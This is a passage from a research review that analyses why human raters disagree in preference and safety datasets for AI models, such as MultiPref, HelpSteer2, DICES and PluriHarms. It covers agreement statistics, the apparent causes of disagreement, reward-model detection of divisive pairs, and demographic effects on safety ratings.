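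Rater error alone could produce rates like these. Suppose four raters have identical tastes and each picks the worse response by mistake 12% of the time. Leaving ties aside, all four will agree on about 60% of pairs (0.88⁴ + 0.12⁴), and the other 40% will show disagreement. Three raters with the same error rate would split on only 32%, so part of the gap between MultiPref and HelpSteer2 may come from the number of raters.

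Disagreement also depends on how raters are asked. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released direct preferences that HelpSteer2's raters had given alongside their scores. Kappa was 0.489 for these preferences, compared with 0.389 for those that Zhang and colleagues derived by subtracting one response's score from the other's. The two scales differ, so the comparison is loose, but some of the disagreement in HelpSteer2 probably comes from turning scores into preferences. Raters still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score.

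Wang and colleagues then raised kappa to 0.878 by filtering. They kept the three closest answers for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart, and dropped another 22% where the average preference rounded to zero. Kappa was bound to rise, because they removed answers and pairs for disagreeing. In one example of a pair to exclude, two raters favor each side, with answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3, but a researcher looking for types of rater would want to keep that pair.

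*HelpSteer2* filtered its helpfulness scores in much the same way, excluding about half of all annotations, and kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Some of that rise may be a real improvement, because *HelpSteer2* also clarified its guidelines, including how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Clearer guidelines could settle disagreements that came only from different readings of the task.

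### What the splits are about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check the categories. A pair could have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
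| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complied, the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refused in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response answered in 356 words and the other in 53. In HelpSteer2, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server's good qualities and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

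The three coders agreed moderately well. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The percentages are rough. Even if they came from all 150 pairs the researchers read in each dataset, a figure of 38% would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

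Disagreements also depend on which prompts the dataset makers chose. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which explains why refusals divided its raters so often. Nearly all of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Safety disagreements need their own analysis, since they may vary with raters' backgrounds.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotation error, with more than 75% of it influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Their taxonomy cannot fully support this, because its "errors" are mistakes in the responses. It has no category for a rater who misread the question or clicked carelessly, and a coder can nearly always find some difference in length or format to explain a disagreement.

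As a control, the coders could also have labeled pairs on which all the raters agreed, without knowing which pairs were which. If 38% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, verbosity would not explain the disagreements. MultiPref's raters gave reasons for their choices, and HelpSteer2's wrote justifications for their direct preferences, so researchers could also compare the causes the coders assigned with the reasons the raters gave.

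The verbosity finding has some indirect support. In the filtered HelpSteer2 data, a response's verbosity has almost no correlation with its helpfulness score (0.06). This could be because some people liked long answers and others liked short ones, or because nobody cared much about length.

### Can a reward model spot the divisive pairs?

If DPL works as intended, it should predict a wider spread of scores for responses that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by training reward models from Llama 3 8B and evaluating them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

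Their measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair above a randomly chosen non-divisive one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

An ordinary reward model gives no spread, so Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap between its two scores as a sign of disagreement. For mean-and-variance models, they weighed the gap against the spread:

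|mean of A − mean of B| − λ × (standard deviation of A + standard deviation of B)

A lower value means a more divisive pair. They chose the weight λ using 500 other pairs with known disagreement.

One mean-and-variance model used the original DPL loss, which considers only the winner of each comparison and ignores ties. A second used a new loss that covers the whole range of answers. This model predicts a normal distribution for the difference between the two responses' scores. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a clear preference for A, with the same cut-offs in reverse for B. Training brings the predicted shares of these answers close to the shares among the actual raters. The loss also accounts for the tendency of one rater's scores for two similar responses to rise and fall together.

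Suppose the predicted difference has a mean of 1. With a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 31% of raters will clearly prefer A and fewer than 1% will clearly prefer B. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts that 43% will clearly prefer A and 20% will clearly prefer B, so the pair is divisive.

The fixed cut-offs solve another problem with the original loss. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes none of the original model's predictions, so the size of a spread has no meaning on its own. With fixed cut-offs, doubling every mean and standard deviation would lower the predicted share of ties, which can be checked against the raters' answers.

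For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicts how raters will distribute their scores from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are fairly likely. In the table, accuracy is the share of raters' preferences that the model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
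| Ordinary, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Ordinary, every rater's label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| DPL, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier | not trained | not trained | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The original DPL loss had an AUROC near 0.55 on MultiPref, barely above chance. If the test counted only pairs with clear preferences on both sides, about 55 of the 500 MultiPref pairs were divisive. The margin of error would then be about 0.08, making the result compatible with chance. The revised loss did better on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 it beat the original by only 0.009.

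However, this may be an unfair test of DPL. The model with the original loss predicted only 53.3% of preferences on MultiPref, while in the HH-RLHF experiment the mean-and-variance model was about as accurate as a standard reward model. Something probably went wrong in the MultiPref training run, and a model that can barely predict which response people prefer is unlikely to identify the responses they disagree about.

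Even the better detectors would be weak in practice. Suppose 11% of pairs are divisive, a detector has an AUROC of 0.615, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for divisive and other pairs. If a developer flagged the highest-scoring fifth of pairs, about 17% of them would be divisive, compared with 11% of a random sample. These detectors were also trained on data with several ratings per pair. HH-RLHF has only one choice per pair, so a detector trained on it would have much less to learn from.

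The ordinary reward models scored below 0.5, so if anything they had larger score gaps on divisive pairs than on other pairs. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated scores had an average gap of 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most of them called a tie, and 1.34 when they had clear but opposing preferences. A detector that relies on small gaps will therefore confuse agreed ties with strongly divided pairs.

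Zhang and colleagues also used their classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores chatbots on real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts the classifier ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the AI judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight had underspecified tasks. Both kinds of prompt are plausibly divisive, but Zhang and colleagues did not read 50 random prompts for comparison, so it is unclear how much the classifier helped.

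### What 25 raters per item add

Four raters are too few to show reliably how people divide. If 70% of people prefer one response, four raters will still all agree about a quarter of the time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgements per item for 50 prompts with no single right answer. For each prompt, raters scored 15 responses from 1 to 5 (18,750 ratings in total) and compared 10 pairs of responses, marking their preference as strong or weak (12,500 comparisons).

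Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all 25 people choose the same option and rises as their answers spread out. Most pairs had high entropy. But entropy ignores the order of the options. If 12 people say that response A is slightly better and 13 say that it is much better, the entropy is the same as if 12 had said that A is much better and 13 had said that B is much better. So a pair can have high entropy even when everyone agrees on which response is better.

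Some of the disagreement may also come from responses that are hard to tell apart. *Artificial Hivemind* finds that different chatbots give very similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results formed two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The raters saw distinct responses, but two versions of the river metaphor could still split them about evenly even if their tastes were the same.

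Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The correlations were substantially lower on the items with the most disagreement, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as the models being worse calibrated to human judgement when tastes vary. But part of the drop is probably because the averages cluster near the middle when raters are evenly divided, and any set of scores will correlate less with averages that hardly vary.

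The 25 judgements accurately measure how people divide on each item. Nobody judged an item twice, so the judgements don't show how much of that division would remain if the same people were asked again.

### Experts and ordinary raters in MultiPref

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested how much MultiPref's known split between experts and crowdworkers matters. The main analysis covers the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Experts and crowdworkers gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

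This may reflect a difference between experts and crowdworkers, but noise could also produce it. If all four raters had the same tastes and each picked the better response 82% of the time, the two groups would still pick opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group agreed internally, leaving ties aside. One could test this by shuffling the labels, so that two randomly chosen raters for each pair count as the "experts", and recalculating the 9.2% figure. If it stayed about the same, expertise would explain almost none of the reversals. Jha does not report this check.

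The split cannot explain most of the disagreement, because the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Ties must account for part of this, since they make up about 26% of MultiPref's annotations according to *ResponseRank*. Two experts can often differ just because one called a tie.

On average, the experts and crowdworkers also had similar preferences. Jha ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref by win rate, once with each group's labels, and the two rankings were identical. The largest change in any chatbot's win rate was 2.8 points. Jha warns that a longer leaderboard would be less stable, and estimates an 86% chance that switching groups would change the rank of at least one of ten chatbots.

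The best evidence of a real difference comes from AI judges. Jha had three open models judge a sample of the pairs, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. Those figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same answer when the order of the responses was reversed. With all pairs included, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three could be zero. Jha first attributed the gap to noisy labels, but withdrew this explanation because noisy labels should produce a larger gap for the more consistent judges, and theirs was smaller, so the cause is still unknown.

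### Do the same people take the same side?

The explanations so far concern the pairs of responses. A long answer next to a short one may divide raters, but the taxonomy and the AUROC test would give the same results whether particular people always preferred the long answer or everyone's preferences changed from day to day. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether individual raters behaved consistently.

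There is good evidence that a split vote contains information about the pair. *ResponseRank* trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgement for each MultiPref pair, then added a ranking of the pairs by how strongly all four raters had agreed, so that the models would learn larger score gaps for pairs with more agreement. This improved results on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3 points. Using each rater's own statement of whether a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. So a split vote often means that the overall preference is weak, but this could be either because raters found the choice close or because they had strong, opposing preferences.

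MultiPref's rater codes would allow further analysis. Zhang and colleagues give the number of raters as 189, but the training file has 227 codes. *RE-PO* (2025) used the codes to estimate each rater's reliability, and chatbots trained with these estimates scored better than those trained the standard way. However, a method that estimates only reliability may mistake a different type of rater for a careless one, since someone with unusual but consistent tastes will often disagree with the majority.

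Comparing raters directly would not work well. The 227 raters made about 184 judgements each, and if the assignments were random, any two of them would have judged only two or three of the same pairs.

A better test would look at length, as with OpenAI's workers. A researcher could randomly split each rater's judgements into two halves, with about 68 in each after removing ties, and count how often the rater chose the longer response in each half. If length preferences are lasting, raters who favour long answers in one half should also favour them in the other. If raters' true rates of choosing the longer response had a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, the correlation between the halves would be about 0.4. With 227 raters, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.13. The test should again compare raters on similar material, since MultiPref's experts judged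 questions in their own fields.

A positive result would still fall short of a retest, and HelpSteer2, without rater codes, does not allow even the split-half test.

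## Do safety ratings divide along lines of rater background?

MultiPref's raters often split over whether a chatbot should have refused a request, and these splits could easily follow age, race, gender or politics. Researchers can check this in DICES and PluriHarms, which include raters' backgrounds and many people's ratings of the same material. Some groups rate differently on average, but the groups are small and few of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In DICES, people with the same background also usually differ from one another more than most groups do.

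### A dataset in which every rater judged everything

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) drew two samples from about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each sampled conversation.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123, in the United States | 173, in the United States and India |
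| Raters removed for poor work | 19 | 13 |
| Conversations per rater | All 350 | Only some |
| Safety questions per conversation | 16 | 24 |

Recruitment for DICES-350 targeted equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. The 104 raters kept were 57 women and 47 men. Of the 104, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

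Every rater in DICES-350 judged every conversation, so researchers can separate a rater's strictness from a conversation's risk. If one rater calls 60% of replies unsafe and another calls 20% unsafe, the gap cannot be because the first saw worse conversations. Without repeat judgements, though, researchers cannot tell whether an unusual rating reflects the rater's reaction to that conversation or a careless click.

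The safety questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. If a rater answers "yes" to any of them, that rater is counted as rating the conversation unsafe. This rule magnifies small differences in caution. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 0.5% of questions will mark about 8% of harmless conversations unsafe, and one who does so for 2% will mark 28%.

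### Splitting the variation among raters and conversations

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both samples together with multilevel models, a kind of regression for data in which many ratings share a rater or a conversation. After exclusions they had 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings. Phases 1 and 2 of data collection covered the 990 conversations, and phase 3 covered the other 350.

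The model assumes that each rating comes from a hidden leaning towards "unsafe":

leaning = effects of demographics + rater's own strictness + conversation's own riskiness + random error

The rater answers "safe" if the leaning is below one cut-off, "unsafe" if it is above a higher cut-off, and "unsure" if it is in between. The model assigns each rater a strictness and each conversation a riskiness, and estimates how widely each varies. The method is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a credible interval, the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value under the model's assumptions.

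Homan and colleagues built up the model in stages. The null model has no demographic variables. The linear model adds separate effects for race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and collection phase. The intersectional model lets the effects of gender, age, education and phase differ by race, so it can capture an effect of being an Asian woman that the separate effects of being Asian and being a woman would not predict.

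In the null model, differences between conversations account for about 32% of the variation in leaning and differences between raters for about 28%, once the published spreads are converted back to the model's own scale. The remaining 40% combines random error with individual raters' reactions to particular conversations. Thirteen raters worked on both passes over the 990 conversations, so the data may include repeat judgements that could separate the two, but Homan and colleagues do not report any.

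Adding demographics to the model barely reduced the unexplained spread in raters' strictness, which suggests that background explains little of why some raters are stricter than others. The standard deviation was 0.85 in the null model, 0.90 in the linear model and 0.81 in the intersectional one. In the intersectional model, a college-educated white man of average strictness has a 9% chance of calling a phase 1 conversation of average riskiness unsafe. Among men with the same recorded background, one who is a standard deviation stricter has a 29% chance, and one who is a standard deviation more lenient has a chance of less than 2%.

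Two of the published figures make demographics look more predictive than this. The demographic and phase terms together have a marginal R² (the share of variation the named predictors explain) of 0.28 to 0.30, but part of that comes from the collection phase, which is not a trait of the raters. Predictive fit also seems to improve enormously when researchers add demographics to the model, probably because the software dropped raters who had left a demographic question blank, since 44 people had not reported their race. The fit measure is a sum over all ratings, so a model fitted to fewer ratings automatically looks better. The linear and intersectional models should use the same ratings, and the improvement from one to the other is tiny. Homan and colleagues say the two predict about equally well.

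### Which groups stood out

In the linear model, the largest difference between whole groups is that the 46 South Asian raters leaned towards "unsafe" by 1.12 more than white raters did, with a credible interval from 0.78 to 1.48. This gap is larger than the standard deviation among people of the same background. It is evidence of a group difference, but its cause is uncertain. Raters in the first two phases were recruited in both India and the United States, and the models have no term for country, so some of the effect could come from nationality or from how each pool of raters was hired and trained.

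Homan and colleagues focus more on intersections, especially of race and gender. In their estimates, East Asian women were less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely. Of these two interactions, only the one for East Asian women has an interval that excludes zero.

The size of the East Asian effect depends on the phase. In phase 1, the relevant estimates together put East Asian women 0.66 below white men, which is less than the typical gap of 0.9 between two raters with identical backgrounds. In phase 3, they sum to about zero.

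The intersectional model has 35 interactions between race and gender, age or education. Only the one for East Asian women has an interval that excludes zero, and chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such intervals. Six of the 14 interactions between race and phase also have intervals that exclude zero, far more than chance would give. But these are hard to interpret because the phases used different conversations, mostly different raters and different numbers of safety questions.

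Raters of colour may react more strongly to dangerous material. Phase 3 contained a higher share of conversations that experts had labeled unsafe, and between phases 1 and 3 the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 7% to 13% for white raters and from 11% to 63% for South Asian raters. Homan and colleagues tested the idea on the conversations that experts had graded from benign to extreme. Only Indigenous raters were clearly more sensitive to the grade. Their estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% on benign conversations to 53% on extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for white raters. But the data include only ten Indigenous raters. Those without a college education were an estimated three times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, with an interval from 0.8 to 15.7 times.

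The same analysis contains better evidence for individual differences. Letting each rater have a personal sensitivity to the expert grade improved the model's predictive score by 39 points, compared with 6 points for letting the effects of gender, age, education and severity vary by race.

Age had a more consistent effect, with younger raters more likely to answer "unsafe". The effect was weaker among East Asian raters in the expert-graded data.

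A single conversation can give a misleading impression of how divided the groups are. In one, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says that it will be there when they return. This was called unsafe by 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence in America explains the gap, which is plausible. But with 23 raters in one group and 25 in the other, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in fifty, so a handful of the 350 conversations could show such a gap even if the groups did not differ.

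### Agreement within groups and across them

A group can be as strict on average as everyone else and still object to different conversations. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked for this among the 104 raters in DICES-350 by comparing agreement within a group to agreement between its members and outsiders.

Agreement within a group is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. Agreement across groups uses a matching statistic in which each pair of raters has one member inside the group and one outside. The group association index is the ratio of the two:

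index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. For white men, agreement was 0.218 within the group and 0.173 with outsiders, so the index is 1.26.

Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether an index could have arisen by chance. They kept each rater's 350 answers intact but randomly reassigned the demographic profiles, so that "white men" became nine arbitrary people, and recalculated the index. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution of the index. An ordinary significance test would have wrongly treated each rater's 350 answers as independent evidence.

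They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The table lists the groups whose index was significant before correction.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index | Index survived correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 | Yes |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 | No |
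| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 | No |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 | No |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 | No |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 | No |

Neither age nor gender alone made a detectable difference. This doesn't contradict the age effect in the multilevel models, because younger people can be stricter on average without agreeing especially well with one another. The multilevel models also drew on more raters.

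Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures of agreement, for a total of 140 results on DICES-350. Of these, 32 passed the uncorrected 5% threshold. Chance would produce about 7, or about 14 if the threshold applies separately to unusually high and unusually low values, as the published definition implies. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the excess, although the measures overlap so much that the 32 results are far from independent. Only six remained significant after correction, and four of those concern white men.

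White men stood out because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. The finding therefore reflects, at least partly, a shared leniency. It also rests on nine people. According to the permutation test, nine raters picked at random from this pool would be unlikely to agree so well, but another nine white men might have a quite different index.

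An index below 1 means that members of a group agree with outsiders more than with one another, which suggests that the label combines people who differ. The index for Asian women may be below 1 because GRASP used a single Asian category. In the multilevel models, which separated East Asian from South Asian raters, women in the two groups leaned in opposite directions.

Even the most cohesive group in the table had an alpha of only 0.238, far lower than it would be if demographic groups had settled and opposing standards of safety. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed a dataset of offensive social media posts rated by about 4,300 people from eight world regions. Many more group differences remained significant after correction in that dataset, including some by age. Some of the DICES results that were not significant might therefore reach significance with more raters.

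GRASP and the multilevel models both start from demographic labels, so neither could reveal a type of rater that spans demographic groups, such as people who object to medical advice but tolerate crude jokes. DICES-350 is well suited to finding such types. A researcher could correlate the 350 answers of every pair of raters, look for clusters without using demographic information, and then check the demographics of each cluster.

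### Do some groups agree more with a language model?

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, tested whether language models' safety ratings match some groups of DICES-350 raters better than others. They had five models rate the conversations. When GPT-4 and the individual raters could choose only between safe and unsafe, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the median rater.

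They then split the raters into ten groups by race and gender, measured how well GPT-4 matched each group's average, and tested the results by shuffling the demographic labels 5,000 times. Every group's correlation fell within the range that random groups of the same size would produce. But the ranges were wide. For a random group as large as the Latine women, the range ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so a real disparity of several hundredths would have gone undetected. Movva and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to show whether GPT-4 matches some groups better than others. Their result is also consistent with GRASP, since raters can differ from one another while differing equally from GPT-4.

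The evidence on individuals is more informative. The correlation between a rater's answers and GPT-4's had a standard deviation of 0.107 across the whole pool. Within the ten groups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 among Latine women to 0.132 among Asian men. The spread within groups was not consistently smaller than the spread overall, as it would be if race and gender largely determined how well people matched GPT-4.

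When Movva and colleagues split the human raters into two random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95, although the typical rater correlated only moderately with the average. Both results fit a simple model in which any two raters' answers correlate at about 0.25, so roughly a quarter of the variation in one person's ratings is shared with the other raters. The rest might be lasting personal standards or passing noise.

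Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups had rated a conversation as more unsafe, comparing white raters with Black, Asian and Latine raters in turn. Its predictions were essentially unrelated to the actual differences. GPT-4 may have misunderstood the groups, or many of the differences on single conversations, measured with about 20 people per group, may have been unpredictable noise.

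*SimBench* (2025) includes DICES-990 in a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, with raters grouped by country, age, gender and education. The benchmark can show whether a model predicts a group's answers, but it does not test whether the groups differ.

### Different values or different readings?

A group difference that remains after every correction could still come from groups reading the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues raise this problem for words like "helpful" and note that survey researchers repeatedly find questions that work differently across demographic and cultural groups.

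Survey researchers test whether two groups understand a question differently by comparing members of each group who have the same overall score. In DICES, that would mean comparing how South Asian and white raters who are equally strict overall answered each safety question. A gap on only one question, such as the one about political affiliation, would suggest that the groups understood it differently. DICES includes the separate answers needed for this test, but GRASP and the multilevel models used only the combined rating.

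The raters' guidelines may have influenced everyone's answers. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations as safe that most raters had called unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and received a harmless-looking reply. The raters may have believed, on their own or because of the guidelines, that a chatbot should not give such advice. Movva and colleagues note that the DICES paper did not publish the guidelines in full.

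Ratings in DICES-350 also divide clearly between the crowd and Google's own trust-and-safety experts, who write guidelines for raters. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and on 4% the reverse. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* traces such disagreements to the structure and content of the conversations and to the reasons behind the ratings. This is a known split by job, like the one between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref.

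Removing raters could also hide differences. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. They inspected suspicious cases by hand before excluding anyone, which should have protected careful raters with unusual views, but some may still have been excluded.

### Which traits mattered in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) was designed around disagreement. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, at levels ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous. A search algorithm then picked 150 prompts that covered many kinds of harm, 64% of them from the three middle levels. A hundred people in the United States each rated all 150 prompts in a random order, scoring from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer helpfully. Because everyone rated every prompt, PluriHarms has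 the same crossed design as DICES-350.

The raters also answered questions about their background and took tests of moral outlook, personal values, empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI. Li and colleagues condensed the 21 psychological scores into three factors. One contrasts concern for power and authority with concern for people in general, another combines empathy, fairness and openness, and the third contrasts tradition with pleasure and excitement. These factors summarize questionnaire answers and are not latent types found in the harm ratings.

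Raters disagreed most on prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm range. One of the most divisive prompts was a question about which objects appear most often in self-harm cases in the academic literature. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because people who all rate a prompt near 0 or 100 have little room to differ.

To explain the ratings, Li and colleagues fitted regressions with different sets of predictors.

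| Predictors | Share of variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt and traits of the rater | 30.7% |
| The same, plus combinations of traits and features | 30.0% |

Prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, and those involving psychological or social harm received lower ones. These features mostly explain why some prompts seem worse to everybody. Differences between raters, which are needed to explain why people disagree about a given prompt, contributed much less.

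In PluriHarms, raters who had more experience of online abuse, or used social media more often, gave higher ratings. Men, more educated people and liberals gave lower ones. Race did not predict ratings on its own, whereas in DICES most of the groups that stood out were defined by race or by race and gender. DICES raters judged a chatbot's reply and PluriHarms raters judged a request, but the mismatch in results is still a reason not to treat either list of traits as a general finding about safety.

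Li and colleagues argue that 2.3% is small but systematic, though their method makes that hard to establish. Their regression on traits had a separate baseline for each prompt but none for each rater, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as 150 independent pieces of evidence about, for example, the effect of education. The study has only 100 people from whom to learn about traits.

Chance alone could produce a figure like this. If 100 people were each assigned 13 random numbers, those numbers would on average explain 13/99, or about 13%, of the variation in people's average ratings. If differences between people's averages made up 18% of all the variation in PluriHarms, random traits would explain about 2.4% of the total, slightly more than the real traits did. Li and colleagues don't report that share, but such differences accounted for about 28% of the variation in DICES, though on a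 different scale. Chance could also explain the 6.9% for combinations of traits, because the software chose 24 predictors from a much larger set of candidates.

The effect of the prompts is too large to dismiss in the same way. The regression kept 42 features for 150 prompts, and 42 meaningless features would explain about 28% of the variation between prompts. They could explain 27.3% of the total variation in ratings only if nearly all of it were between prompts, and the raters disagreed too much for that to be true.

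Li and colleagues also report 21 significant combinations of a trait and a prompt feature, out of more than 800 possible. For instance, raters with a stronger orientation towards authority reacted slightly more to sexual content, and white raters reacted slightly more to child harm. The largest effect is 0.036 standard deviations, or about one point on the 100-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 30. Nine of the 21 have p-values below 0.001, but the calculation again treats each person's ratings as independent, so this evidence is weaker than it appears. Including the combinations did not increase the share of variation explained.

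GRASP's permutation test would settle most of this. A researcher could shuffle the 100 trait profiles among the raters, leave everyone's ratings unchanged, rerun the whole procedure, including predictor selection, and see how often shuffled traits explain as much as the real ones. If they rarely did, PluriHarms would contain good evidence that background shapes judgements of harm. Even then, the differences might be unstable, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that many of its raters rated similar prompts inconsistently.

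## Does knowing who the rater is improve prediction?

Knowing who the rater is improves prediction only slightly on the public datasets. On PRISM, adding descriptions of the raters to an ordinary reward model made no reliable difference. On Community Alignment, giving each rater a personal weight for whether a response uses paragraphs or bulleted lists improved predictions by about 1%. Raters probably differ in this preference, but a prediction test can easily miss differences between raters if the responses they choose between are alike.

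### How the test works

The test compares how well two models predict held-out choices. One receives only the text, and the other also receives information about the rater, such as an ID, a profile or weights learned from the rater's earlier choices.

In the simplest version, each rater has a personal weight on some feature of the text, such as formality:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rater's weight × (formality of A − formality of B)))

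Suppose one rater puts a weight of 1 on formality and another a weight of −1. If response A is 2 units more formal than response B, the first rater chooses A 88% of the time and the second 12%. A model that cannot distinguish the raters will be right half the time, and one that can will be right 88% of the time. If A is only 0.1 units more formal, the raters choose it about 52% and 48% of the time. Knowing the rater then adds only two or three percentage points of accuracy because the responses barely differ, even though the raters' tastes are as opposed as before.

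Knowing who the rater is can improve prediction for reasons other than differences in values. People who write their own prompts have favourite topics, so a model that reads text poorly could use the rater's ID to infer the topic. It might learn that one rater likes neutral answers when everyone who asks about religion likes them. Use of the scale can matter too. Comparing two scores from the same person cancels out that person's generosity, but a researcher who discards small score differences will lose more data from people who use a narrow part of the scale. If some raters are careless, a model given rater IDs can learn to predict their choices less confidently, which improves its probabilities even if it gets no more choices right. Country often coincides with language, so an apparent national preference might be a reaction to, for example, clumsy responses in Hindi.

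Two controls help rule these out. One is to give the model another rater's ID or history, which should remove any gain that is specific to the rater. The other is to test on new raters. Among the workers who rated summaries for OpenAI, accuracy rose as much for new workers as for known ones.

### What PRISM shows about its raters

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. The participants all spoke English and were born in 75 countries. The British and American samples were matched to the census, and 33 smaller studies covered other countries. Participants first described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held up to six conversations, normally two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived.

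Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

Different groups asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion affected the choice of topic. About 11% of the effects were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance. For instance, older people talked more about elections and travel, and participants from the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region. If Americans score some models lower, the reason could be the models' answers on abortion.

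To hold the topic fixed, Kirk and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical prompts. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Participants' preferences still differed within such groups, so topic can't be the only cause of the differences. However, participants could have seen answers from different models, and some of the differences could be noise.

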